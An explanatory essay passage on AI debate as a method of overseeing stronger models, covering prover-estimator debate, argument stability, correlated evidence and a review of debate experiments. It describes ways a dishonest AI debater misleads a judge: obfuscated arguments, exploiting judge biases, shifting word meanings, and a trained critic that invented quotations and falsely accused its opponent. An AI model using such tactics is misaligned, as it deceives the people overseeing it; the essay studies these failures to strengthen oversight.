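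Alice defends each claim the same way, using a new statement B for the first and C for the second. This gives four leaf claims, and again only one is false.

| What is actually true | The one false leaf |
|---|---|
| A is false, B is true | If B, then A |
| A is false, B is false | If B implies A, then A |
| A is true, C is true | If C, then A implies F |
| A is true, C is false | If C implies that A implies F, then A implies F |

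If B and C are also even bets, each leaf has a one-in-four chance of being the false one. After ten levels there are 1,024 leaves, and Bob has about a 0.1% chance of guessing the false one.

Alice picks a subclaim that an honest debater might make. It should probably be true if her answer is right and have about a 50% chance of being true if her answer is wrong. After doing this many times, she either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

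Bob could object that the argument looks contrived, but he would have to convince the judge. Barnes said in the comments that an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many physics problems and feeling that this approach makes things messy. The judge can't check that feeling. Honest arguments can look contrived too, because an expert who reached the answer by intuition has to build a longer argument for someone who doesn't share that intuition.

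One commenter suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments first, so that Bob could quote any passage that lacks support. Barnes agreed that this works, but only for arguments short enough to write out. Doubly-efficient debate has the same restriction. The original hope was that debaters could vouch for an argument far too long to write down. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters with realistic limits can do this only if the argument is robust, meaning it would take many flaws to make the conclusion false.

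### Letting Bob say that he doesn't know

In prover-estimator debate, Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true instead of having to find the false one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* sets out the mathematics, and Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) give a plainer summary in *Prover-Estimator Debate*.

Alice is the *prover* and Bob is the *estimator*. Alice answers the main question, and Bob states the probability that the claim in question is true. Each round then has four steps:

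1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, which may depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
4. Alice picks the subclaim that they will debate next.

In the earlier protocols, Bob chose where the debate went. Now Alice chooses, and she gains by finding a subclaim that Bob has misjudged.

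Suppose Bob gives the main claim a 60% chance, but his estimates for the subclaims imply 90%. On average, Alice gains 30 points if she said that 60% was too low and loses 30 if she said it was too high. In the last round, the judge's verdict replaces the implied probability, so if Bob gives a leaf 60% and the judge finds it true, Alice gains 40 points for having said "too low". Alice also receives a small reward at the start, which is larger the more Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer. Bob's score is always the negative of hers.

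This removes the benefit of obfuscation. Suppose Alice divides the possible factors of RSA-2048 into 100 ranges, and neither debater has any idea which one contains the factor. Each range has a 99% chance of not containing the factor, and Bob says so. If Alice calls his estimate for one range too low, she gains one point 99 times in 100 and loses 99 points the other time, so on average she gains nothing. Bob's estimates may depend on one another, so he can still say that one of the ranges must contain the factor.

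### What the proof guarantees

The first result is that an honest Alice can secure a positive average reward whatever Bob does, if she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument meets a condition called stability. If Bob gives a true claim a low probability, he must eventually either give accurate estimates that contradict his earlier ones or face the judge's verdict on a leaf. The stakes rise every round, so Alice's gain at that point outweighs all her earlier losses.

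The second result limits how much Alice can earn by lying. Bob has a strategy that produces estimates she cannot, on average, tell apart from the truth, so she earns close to nothing when she lies, even if her argument is unstable or obfuscated.

Together, these results describe an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds as well as he can. If the conditions hold for nearly all questions, Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 4ε, where ε is the largest error in Bob's estimates that her argument can tolerate. With an ε of 10 percentage points, that guarantees only 60% accuracy, and each round counts 80 times as much as the one before. Lowering ε to 1 point raises the guarantee to 96%, but each round then counts 800 times as much as the one before.

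These guarantees hold on average over many questions, so the judge's scores can still favour the wrong side in a particular debate. The proof also shows that Bob's computation is comparable to Alice's for a fixed number of subclaims per round, *q*, but the bound on Bob's work contains a factor of 2^(2*q*), which is about a million for ten subclaims and about 10^24 for forty. Finally, the proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but it doesn't provide a way to train him to find it, because it constructs the strategy using the true answers.

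Bob must also know what Alice knows. When a commenter asked what happens if only Alice can see the flaw, Irving replied that the debaters should be the same or similar models, and that Bob should have access to Alice's reasoning or context. A stronger Alice might be able to hide a flaw from him.

### Arguments that survive small doubts

An honest Alice needs a stable argument because Bob can split a large lie into many small errors. In the table, her main claim and all its subclaims are true, and Bob doubts each subclaim independently.

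| The main claim needs | Bob's estimate for each subclaim | Implied chance of the main claim |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 subclaims | 99% | 37% |
| All 100 subclaims | 95% | 0.6% |
| A majority of 101 subclaims | 99% | almost 100% |
| A majority of 101 subclaims | 95% | almost 100% |
| A majority of 101 subclaims | 48% | 34% |

If all 100 subclaims must be true for the claim to hold, Bob can give the claim a 37% chance while being only one percentage point off on each subclaim. His estimates are consistent, and Alice can point only to a tiny error. If only a majority must be true, Bob has to give each subclaim less than a 50% chance to cast similar doubt on the claim. Alice can then pick any subclaim and show that he is badly wrong.

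An argument is *(ε, ρ)-stable* if changing each subclaim's probability by less than ε changes the main claim's probability by less than ρ times ε. The main theorem uses a ρ of one half, so if each subclaim's probability changes by less than 10 percentage points, the main claim's probability must change by less than 5.

Even a short argument can fail this test. The clinic can open only if both the building and the staff are ready. If both are certain to be ready but Bob gives each an independent 91% chance, his estimate of the chance that the clinic can open is 17 points too low.

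Stability therefore rules out most arguments in which every step matters, including Alice's honest proof that the primality test works. Barnes was impressed by the technical work, but said in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary that prover-estimator debate does not solve her original examples. She had wanted a way to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones. The protocol can make obfuscated arguments lose, but it may also make fragile honest ones lose, as Irving's protocol for human error did.

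This matters less if most true answers have a stable argument. Barnes thought it plausible that the honest debaters in her trials could have found more stable arguments by using several independent lines of evidence. She also thought her method of obfuscation might fail for some claims, depending on what the debaters know.

Jacob Pfau, another participant in the discussion, suggested testing how often stable arguments exist by asking whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters would see the textbook's proof, but the judge wouldn't. Alice would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear, and Pfau did not know what independent evidence for that would look like.

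### Evidence that fails together

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* shows how to make an argument stable by adding evidence. Alice replaces each question for the judge with several questions that bear on the same point, and takes the majority answer. John von Neumann used a similar idea in 1956 to design reliable circuits from unreliable parts. Each level of voting multiplies the evidence required, so with 11 inputs to each vote and three levels, Alice needs 1,331 pieces of evidence for each original question.

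The method works only if the pieces of evidence are independent, and the protocol does not check this. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, a 2026 post by an independent student, analyzes what happens when they aren't. Suppose every study of the migraine drug relies on the same patient database, which is wrong 10% of the time. Each study is then wrong 10% of the time, as it could be if the errors were independent, but all the studies are wrong together.

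| Pieces of evidence | Majority is wrong if errors are independent | Majority is wrong if all share one source of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 10% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 10% |

A judge who measures how often each study is wrong will find the same 10% in both cases. A weaker correlation between errors also limits how much additional evidence can help. If the correlation between any two errors is 0.01, then by one standard measure a billion pieces of evidence are worth no more than 100 independent ones.

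For a given correlation, a blind spot that spoils just over half the evidence can do more harm than one that spoils all of it, which the post calls the worst case. If each piece of evidence is wrong 10% of the time and the correlation is 0.1, the first can make a large vote fail about 5% of the time, while the second makes it fail about 1% of the time. The post's main argument survives this correction, although the post says no specialist has checked it. The argument doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes independence, but it shows why a developer who relies on these votes needs independence for safety as well as usefulness.

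The post suggests estimating the correlation from a prover's past debates and not relying on the vote if the correlation is too high. It acknowledges that a patient prover could build up a clean record before cheating. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a human judge, given three pieces of evidence, could accurately judge whether they are independent. If Alice's case depends on their independence, the judge must assess that claim correctly too.

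### The judge's verdict still decides the last round

Prover-estimator debate relies on the judge at the leaf as much as earlier protocols do. The last round carries the highest stakes, and its rules score Bob against the judge's verdict. If the judge accepts a false leaf, an honest Bob who gave it a low probability loses.

Charlie Steiner, a commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, described how Alice could exploit a predictable bias in the judge, such as a tendency to reject anything that sounds negative. Alice first claims that 95% of patients have no side effects, then supports this with the claim that 5% of patients do. The two claims are equivalent, but the judge would accept the first and reject the second. If Bob gives both the same high probability, he loses when the judge rejects the second. If he lowers his estimate for the second to match the judge, he contradicts his estimate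 for the first, which Alice can also exploit.

Irving replied that even if the judge ruled on every leaf claim, a systematic bias could make the resulting answer unsafe. Prover-estimator debate only helps a debate reproduce the answer that those rulings would give.

### A trial that did not get going

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe what they call the first full trial of prover-estimator debate with language models. Their models debated answers to multiple-choice questions about long passages. The prover and estimator started as copies of the same 1-billion-parameter model, and Guan and Hou also tried models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. Larger models acted as the judge. Guan and Hou scored the estimator on how well its probabilities matched the judge's verdicts, and rewarded the prover for exposing the estimator's errors and reaching correct answers.

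The models learned very little. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover's behaviour hardly changed. In a sample debate between the 3-billion-parameter models, the subclaims were barely related to the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave every claim a probability near 50%.

Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives do not suit the way language models learn, and that the failure is not merely a matter of scale. Their results can't establish either claim, because a prover that barely changes can't show where the incentives would lead, and larger models might have produced coherent subclaims from the start. Guan and Hou also acknowledge that they used shallow trees and did not measure obfuscation, so the trial provides almost no evidence about the problem the protocol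 was designed to solve.

### True claims that mislead together

A dishonest debater can sometimes win using only true claims. Suppose Alice argues for a migraine drug by claiming that 2,000 patients took it in a trial and that their migraines fell by half. Both claims are true, but she leaves out that migraines also fell by half among the patients who took a placebo. If the rules let her opponent, Bob, challenge only one of her claims, the judge will correctly accept whichever one he picks, and Alice will win.

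Barnes and Christiano responded by adding to each round the question of which answer is better, given everything the debaters have said in that round. They called this a *meta-debate*. Bob can choose that question instead of one of Alice's claims and bring up the placebo group. The debate may then narrow to whether the placebo patients improved, which the judge can look up.

The judge must also recognise that the placebo result matters. The formal protocols avoid this difficulty by setting a correct rule for combining the subclaims, so true subclaims can't support a false conclusion. Ordinary arguments rarely come with such a rule, so the judge may also have to decide whether the claims support the conclusion. Ought's judges often missed gaps between the claims and the conclusion.

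### A word with two meanings

Alice can also change what a word means from one branch to another, as the dishonest debater did with "the iceberg" in the physics trials. Each claim is true in the sense she gives the word in that branch, so a judge who sees only one branch will always rule for her.

Barnes and Christiano's team dealt with this through cross-examination, in which Bob questions an earlier copy of Alice. If copies of Alice explain a statement differently, he can quote the contradiction to the judge. For human debaters, the team also considered using a teammate who has read the debate only up to the disputed statement. This gives debaters a reason to leave clear notes about what they mean.

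Prover-estimator debate has a similar safeguard. In the last round, Alice must supply the relevant part of her proof without seeing the rest of the debate, so that all her answers come from one consistent proof.

Cross-examination can't expose an obfuscated argument. Alice can define every word and answer every question consistently, because neither she nor her copies know where the flaw is.

### Plausible steps to an implausible result

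Debate can check a long computation by repeatedly halving the disputed part until the debaters disagree about only one step. Irving and colleagues pointed out that this fails when the computation involves chance.

Suppose the town planning a reservoir wants to see a typical run of a weather simulation in which each day has a 50% chance of rain. Alice wants the reservoir to look useless, so she presents a run of 100 dry days. Bob can ask the judge about any of those days, but the judge will always correctly find a dry day plausible, even though the chance of 100 in a row is less than one in 10^30.

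The debaters could fix the random numbers in advance, so that the simulation has only one correct result. This restores the guarantee in theory, but Irving and colleagues thought trained debaters probably couldn't learn to play this version, especially if the system is chaotic, meaning that tiny changes soon lead to large ones.

Bob could also count the dry days. About 50 would be normal, so 100 shows that the run is not typical. But he needs to find a quantity that reveals the trick, and Irving and colleagues doubted that one always exists.

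Bob's third option is to present another plausible run in which the reservoir fills up. That would show that Alice's run alone can't settle the question. But a dishonest Bob could challenge a typical run the same way by presenting a freak wet season, and the judge would find each day of that run plausible too. Irving and colleagues left open how to design a natural debate about a simulation with random steps.

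## Why do most debate experiments leave the assumption untested?

Most debate experiments are *end-to-end experiments*, which score only the judge's final answer to the whole question. A debate can reach the wrong answer because the judge misjudged the last claim or because the honest debater never found the false claim, and the score doesn't show which happened.

Researchers start with questions that have known answers, usually with one right and one wrong option. They put the judge at a disadvantage, either by hiding a text that the debaters can read or by choosing a less skilled judge. One debater normally has to defend the right option and the other the wrong one. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks an option, and the researchers report how often the judge was right. They often compare debate with consultancy. Zhang and colleagues note that consultancy resembles ordinary use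 of AI because a person has to decide whether to accept a single model's answer.

Suppose two debaters argue about why a starship captain turned back before reaching a planet. Alice says he was afraid, and Bob says he had orders. They make a dozen claims about his letters, his mood and a remark to his first officer, and the judge picks Alice's answer. If fear is the right answer, the experiment counts the debate as a success without recording which claims the judge believed or whether the judge was right about any of them.

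### A story the judge cannot read

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had human debaters argue for one or two turns over answers to QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long passages. The debates did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy, according to the review of earlier work in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reported a clear gain from debate the following year. Its 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. The judges could not read the science-fiction stories, which averaged about 28,000 characters. Debaters could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The judge could question both sides and decide when to stop, but lost a few points for every extra round. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74%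 of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy.

Khan and colleagues (2024) also hid the passage but used AI debaters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* summarises their finding that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. In consultancy, however, Recchia and colleagues note that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

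Experiments that hide the story from the judge can protect the judge from invented quotations. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges saw certified quotations highlighted in yellow and knew that these matched the story word for word. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a program that searches the story for each passage a debater marks as a quotation. The program labels the quotation verified if the exact words appear and unverified otherwise, even if the debater only made a copying error. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations.

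Suppose Alice quotes the captain as writing that he "could not face another winter there". Whether his letter contains those words is a leaf claim that the program settles, so even a gullible judge who follows the labels will get it right. The judge still has to decide how the words bear on the question, for example whether the captain was telling the truth. Ought's judges often failed at steps like this, but a debate transcript contains many of them and the final score does not measure each one separately.

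Software can do the same in any dispute over a stored document, but it can't settle whether a risk is small, what a deleted sensor feed contained, or whether a reservoir will prevent rationing.

The Anthropic project deliberately left out the claim tree. Under an agenda developed with New York University, the judge weighs the entire argument without having to focus on a single *crux*, the point on which a disagreement turns. The researchers behind the agenda expected this to make debate less brittle, but accepted that some questions would require extreme amounts of resources to resolve or be impossible to resolve. In the experiment, the two debaters did not see each other's arguments, so neither could challenge a particular claim.

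Training the debater and the judge together raised the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge who saw only the question and the two options was right about 67% of the time. Accuracy also depended heavily on which debater was stronger, so the score partly measured debating skill.

The New York University team examined why its judges went wrong. In 46% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33%, the judge had ended the debate after a single round or right after switching answers, so nobody could respond to the judge's final reasoning. This analysis separates some of the debaters' failures from the judge's, but it covers whole debates that ended in a wrong verdict and doesn't measure how often the judge erred on single claims.

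### When the judge can see the problem

When only the debaters can read the story, it is hard to know why debate helps, because they may just be finding the relevant passage for the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can read the passage too. They also report that Kenton and colleagues (2024) extended the experiments to mathematics, code and logic with weak AI judges and found smaller gains over consultancy. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly.

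Elasky and colleagues gave their judges a full view of 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles about patterns in grids. One model proposed an answer and defended it. A copy of that model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. Neither debater had to defend an answer it thought was wrong. The study scored judges by *macro-F1*, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

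Adding the critic raised this score by 14 to 16 points over consultancy for three of the five debater-judge pairs. It made no measurable difference for the other two. In one of the three pairs that improved, giving the judge a simpler instruction halved the gain.

The researchers also reviewed the judges' explanations to see whether the judges had checked anything themselves. In the successful pairs, judges had done their own checking in at least 91% of the debates they judged correctly. In the unsuccessful pairs, adding a critic reduced that share from 82% to 31% and from 67% to 53%. Those judges tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it.

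This comes close to measuring single-step verifiability, but a judge can check a claim and still get it wrong. Elasky and colleagues describe one debate in which the judge settled the disputed point correctly and another in which it did not.

In the successful debate, a program had to build a tree of *n* nodes in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given total, *s*. The program ruled out only totals below *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without the critic, the judge tried the supplied examples and approved the program. The critic offered a case with three nodes and a total of 3, where the smallest possible total is 5. The judge worked through the case and rejected the program.

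In the other debate, the honest critic pointed out that a program gave the wrong output when its input was zero. The judge drew up a table of checks that wrongly gave the program a special rule for zero, and dismissed the objection with high confidence. The critic had reduced the dispute to a claim that the judge could have settled by reading the code.

These are effectively verdicts on leaf claims, but two examples are too few to estimate an error rate. The debates also did little to narrow the dispute. In the successful pairs, the critic's first message produced the whole gain, and removing the later speeches changed at most 6% of the verdicts.

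*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tested what happens when models train on the judge's verdicts. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained one model to play both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. A weaker model was the judge. The accuracy of Alice's final answers peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when she trained on the judge's ratings without a critic. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%. With the critic, her accuracy also stayed near its peak.

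The judge in this experiment had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, not whether her reasoning was. Even if Bob shows that one of her steps is wrong, the answer may still be right, so the judge may have to solve the problem again. The researchers acknowledge that this is much harder than confirming a single error and removes some of debate's theoretical advantage.

Their transcripts suggest how a trained critic can exploit a weak judge. When the researchers prevented the judge from reasoning at length, Bob routinely made up quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. The judge could see the problem and her solution but was easily swayed. A program that checks quotations might have stopped some of this. Letting Alice reply also improved the judge's decisions. These observations are qualitative, so they show that a judge can fall for false local claims but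 not how often.

### Claims people already have opinions about

A judge's score can also reflect what the judge already knew. Recchia and colleagues concluded this in *Confirmation Bias* after reanalyzing data from a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who answered hard questions with an AI model's help did better than either people or the model alone. But on questions of factual knowledge, people who chatted with the model for more than one turn were less likely to answer correctly. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the gains came partly from people giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's when they didn't.

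A person can get a high score without assessing any arguments by answering the questions they know and trusting the model on the rest. Someone who knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest will get 55% right. Suppose the model gets 70% right, and does equally well on the questions the person knows and the ones they don't. If the person trusts the model instead of guessing, they will get 40% + 0.7 × 60%, or 82%.

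Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with 192 people, in which reading arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In another of their experiments, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Participants were checking long answers rather than single claims, but the result is a concern for debate because debate relies on judges being able to look things up.

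Researchers can guard against judges' prior knowledge by using fictional stories. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges began 91% of debates with 45% to 55% confidence in each answer. Another safeguard is to ask judges for their answers before and after the debate.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* did this with 121 claims about COVID-19, including one about whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Half of its 68 judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, with a gain of about seven points in each group. Accuracy was 61.4% before consultancy and 60.0% after it.

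People disagree about these claims in public, but experts had already checked them against scientific articles, and the researchers kept only claims that reliable sources could settle. The result is encouraging for debates with biased judges, but it doesn't show what happens when the evidence leaves the question open.

Consultancy's poor result also depends on how often the lone adviser has to argue for a falsehood. Combining the paper's figures gives a final judge accuracy of 84% when the adviser defended the truth and 37% when it defended a falsehood. The researchers made it defend a falsehood about half the time. If judges responded the same way to an adviser that defended the truth more than about 70% of the time, consultancy would have beaten debate. Elasky and colleagues avoided this problem by letting the adviser defend its own answer.

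In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, judges chose between a true and a false statement. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

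The researchers also asked some people about a different claim from the one they had just seen debated. Someone might read a debate about US policy on supersonic airliners and then answer a question about an accident in 2000. Accuracy was 58.4% after the debate, compared with 50.6% on the earlier question. People may have learned something about the wider topic, but the result was not statistically significant.

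In both studies of prior beliefs, the answers people gave before the debate come closest to verdicts on single claims, because people had to judge one statement without hearing any argument. But those answers don't give a fair error rate for leaf claims, because the researchers deliberately recruited many people with mistaken beliefs and the judges had not yet seen any evidence. By the end of a debate, the judge has read several speeches containing many other claims, and the final choice doesn't show which of them mattered.

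### Looking for the crux

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models look for the crux of their disagreement. The crux could be a premise, a reasoning step or a smaller question, so it resembles a leaf claim.

Researchers gave hard multiple-choice questions to pairs of different AI models and kept the 620 that exactly one model in the pair answered correctly. In each round, both models identified a crux, then kept their answer or adopted the other's. After at most five rounds, a weaker model read the discussion and gave the final answer.

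The judge was right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after debates in which the models had to keep their original answers. One of the two answers was always right, so picking one at random would have given 50%. The judge was right 57.0% of the time after reading separate arguments from both models. Always accepting the more accurate model's answer would have given 64.6%, although a judge might not know in advance which model that was.

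The judge had very little to decide. In the figures on how often the judge followed the models, the models reached agreement in 607 cases, and the judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of them. In the 12 cases where the models still disagreed, the judge picked one of their two answers. Jiang and colleagues scored the final answers, not the judge's verdicts on the cruxes.

The method also assumes that the models are generally trying to find the truth. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest model could undermine the method, as it could undermine debate. The result suggests that cooperative models can often correct each other, but the experiment doesn't test whether a judge can settle the crux when one side tries to mislead.

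### Changed minds

Persuasion experiments measure changes in people's opinions or behaviour, not whether people can verify a single step of an argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. People rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared in advance. In a later experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

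A change in someone's support for a policy can't be marked right or wrong. The rating would look the same whether the persuader had informed the person or misled them. The persuader also had no opponent to challenge what they said.

These results still matter for debate design. When Hackenburg and colleagues made AI write messages of human length at human speed, it lost its advantage over debaters who had practised against it. In the Google DeepMind experiments, Bob won almost every debate until the researchers limited the length of his critiques. Both results suggest that the volume of argument alone can sway a judge. Narrowing a debate to one short claim might reduce this effect, but neither experiment tested that.

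### What the experiments measured

The studies differ most in what the judge can see and in how anyone checks the evidence.

| Study | What the judge sees | How evidence is checked | What the researchers score | Is a single claim isolated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | Speeches and short quotations, but not the story | Certified quotations match the story | Choice between two answers | No |
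| *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* | One argument for each answer, but not the story | Software verifies quotations | Choice between two answers | No |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Arguments with citations, but not the articles | The judge cannot check the citations directly | True-or-false verdict before and after | Only before the debate |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | Two statements and a debate | The judge relies on prior knowledge and the arguments | Choice between the statements before and after | Only before the debate |
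| Elasky and colleagues | The full problem, a proposed answer and a critique | The judge can test claims against the problem | Verdict on the answer, and whether the judge did its own checking | In some examples, without an error rate |
| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | The full problem, a solution and a critique | The judge can test claims against the problem | Accuracy of the final answer and of the judge's verdict on it | No |
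| Jiang and colleagues | The question and the models' discussion | The judge relies on its own reasoning | Final answer | The models look for a crux, but nobody scores the verdict on it |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | A conversation with one persuader | The listener decides what to believe | Change in attitude, or money donated | No |

### Isn't the final answer what matters?

A developer wants right answers, so scoring the judge on every small claim may seem unnecessary. The final score already reflects the debaters' skill, the path they took and the judge's mistakes. A judge who misreads one piece of evidence may still reach the right conclusion from the rest. If judges are right in 84% of debates about stories, that is good evidence that the whole procedure helps those judges with those debaters and questions.

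A judge in a debate experiment could reach 84% accuracy for very different reasons. Honest debaters might reach the decisive claim in 68% of debates, with the judge always deciding it correctly and guessing between two answers in the rest, which gives 68% plus half of 32%. Or the debaters might always reach the decisive claim, and the judge might get it wrong 16% of the time. Stronger honest debaters would help in the first case but not in the second, where a dishonest debater could also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

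A judge can also be right for bad reasons. In pilot debates on mathematics, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached the correct answer through nonsensical steps, even on olympiad problems released only months earlier. If a critic exposes one of these steps, the objection is valid but the answer is still correct, so a judge who ignores the objection scores better than one who takes it seriously.

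The most important limit is the choice of questions. Researchers can calculate accuracy only when they know the right answers, but developers need debate most when nobody does. Success on checkable questions is relevant evidence, especially if the judge could not check them alone. It is weaker evidence about a debate that ends on whether drowsiness is acceptable, which a quotation or worked example may not settle. The Google DeepMind researchers warn that judges may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from plausible argument on subjective questions. Elasky and colleagues also treat success on less clearly defined tasks as a hypothesis.

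### A test of the assumption

A direct test would need a correct verdict for every leaf claim as well as for the main question. Elasky and colleagues suggest starting with mathematics problems graded with a rubric. Each rubric item is a small claim that someone can check. Researchers could also build claim trees with other kinds of leaves, as long as they know whether each leaf is true and the judge does not.

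| Kind of leaf | Example | How the researchers know the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The captain's letter mentions winter | They search the letter |
| Calculation | 91 is prime | They compute the answer |
| Judgment call | On balance, the studies support the drug | Experts judge it separately and agree almost unanimously |
| Fact hidden from the judge | The sensor showed a crack in the anchor | They keep a sealed copy of the reading |
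| Forecast | The town will ration water this summer | They use a past summer that the models' training data does not cover |

Judgment calls on which experts remain divided would have to stay out of the test.

Experiments should report judge accuracy on records and on judgment calls separately. Suppose a judge is right about 98% of records and 60% of judgment calls, and the debaters always reach the claim that decides the question. If nine debates in ten end on a record, the judge will be right 94% of the time. If trained debaters steer every debate to a judgment call, the judge will be right only 60% of the time.

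The debaters should train against the judge before the test, because untrained debaters may not know which claims the judge gets wrong. They could train against a model that predicts human verdicts, then face human judges in the final test. The researchers should also ask the judge about leaves chosen at random. If the judge makes more mistakes on the leaves that debaters choose, the difference shows how much testing on random leaves alone would understate the judge's error rate in debates.

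Each debate should end on one final claim, or leaf, and the judge should rule on it before answering the main question. Under the rule that whoever wins the leaf wins the debate, there are four possible results.

| Verdict on the last claim | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The debate worked as intended |
| Right | Wrong | The honest debater failed to bring the debate to a claim that would win it |
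| Wrong | Wrong | The judge's mistake cost the honest debater the win |
| Wrong | Right | The judge's mistake cancelled out a mistake by the honest debater |

The last result can occur when Alice's main claim is false but Bob, the honest debater, challenges a true leaf. If the judge wrongly rejects the leaf, Bob wins. An end-to-end experiment would count this as a success, although both Bob and the judge made a mistake.

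To find the cause of a wrong answer, researchers can replace the judge's verdict on the leaf with the true one. If the honest debater would then have won, the judge's mistake caused the wrong answer; if not, the path the debate took did. In a debate where the judge weighs the whole transcript, researchers could tell a new judge the true verdict on the disputed claim and see whether the final answer changes.

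The test would have to be large, because small error rates are hard to measure. A judge would need to get about 300 independent claims of one kind right in a row before researchers could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%. Testing all five kinds would take at least 1,500 debates, more than three times as many as people judged in the COVID-19 study. Any mistake by the judge would increase the number of debates needed.
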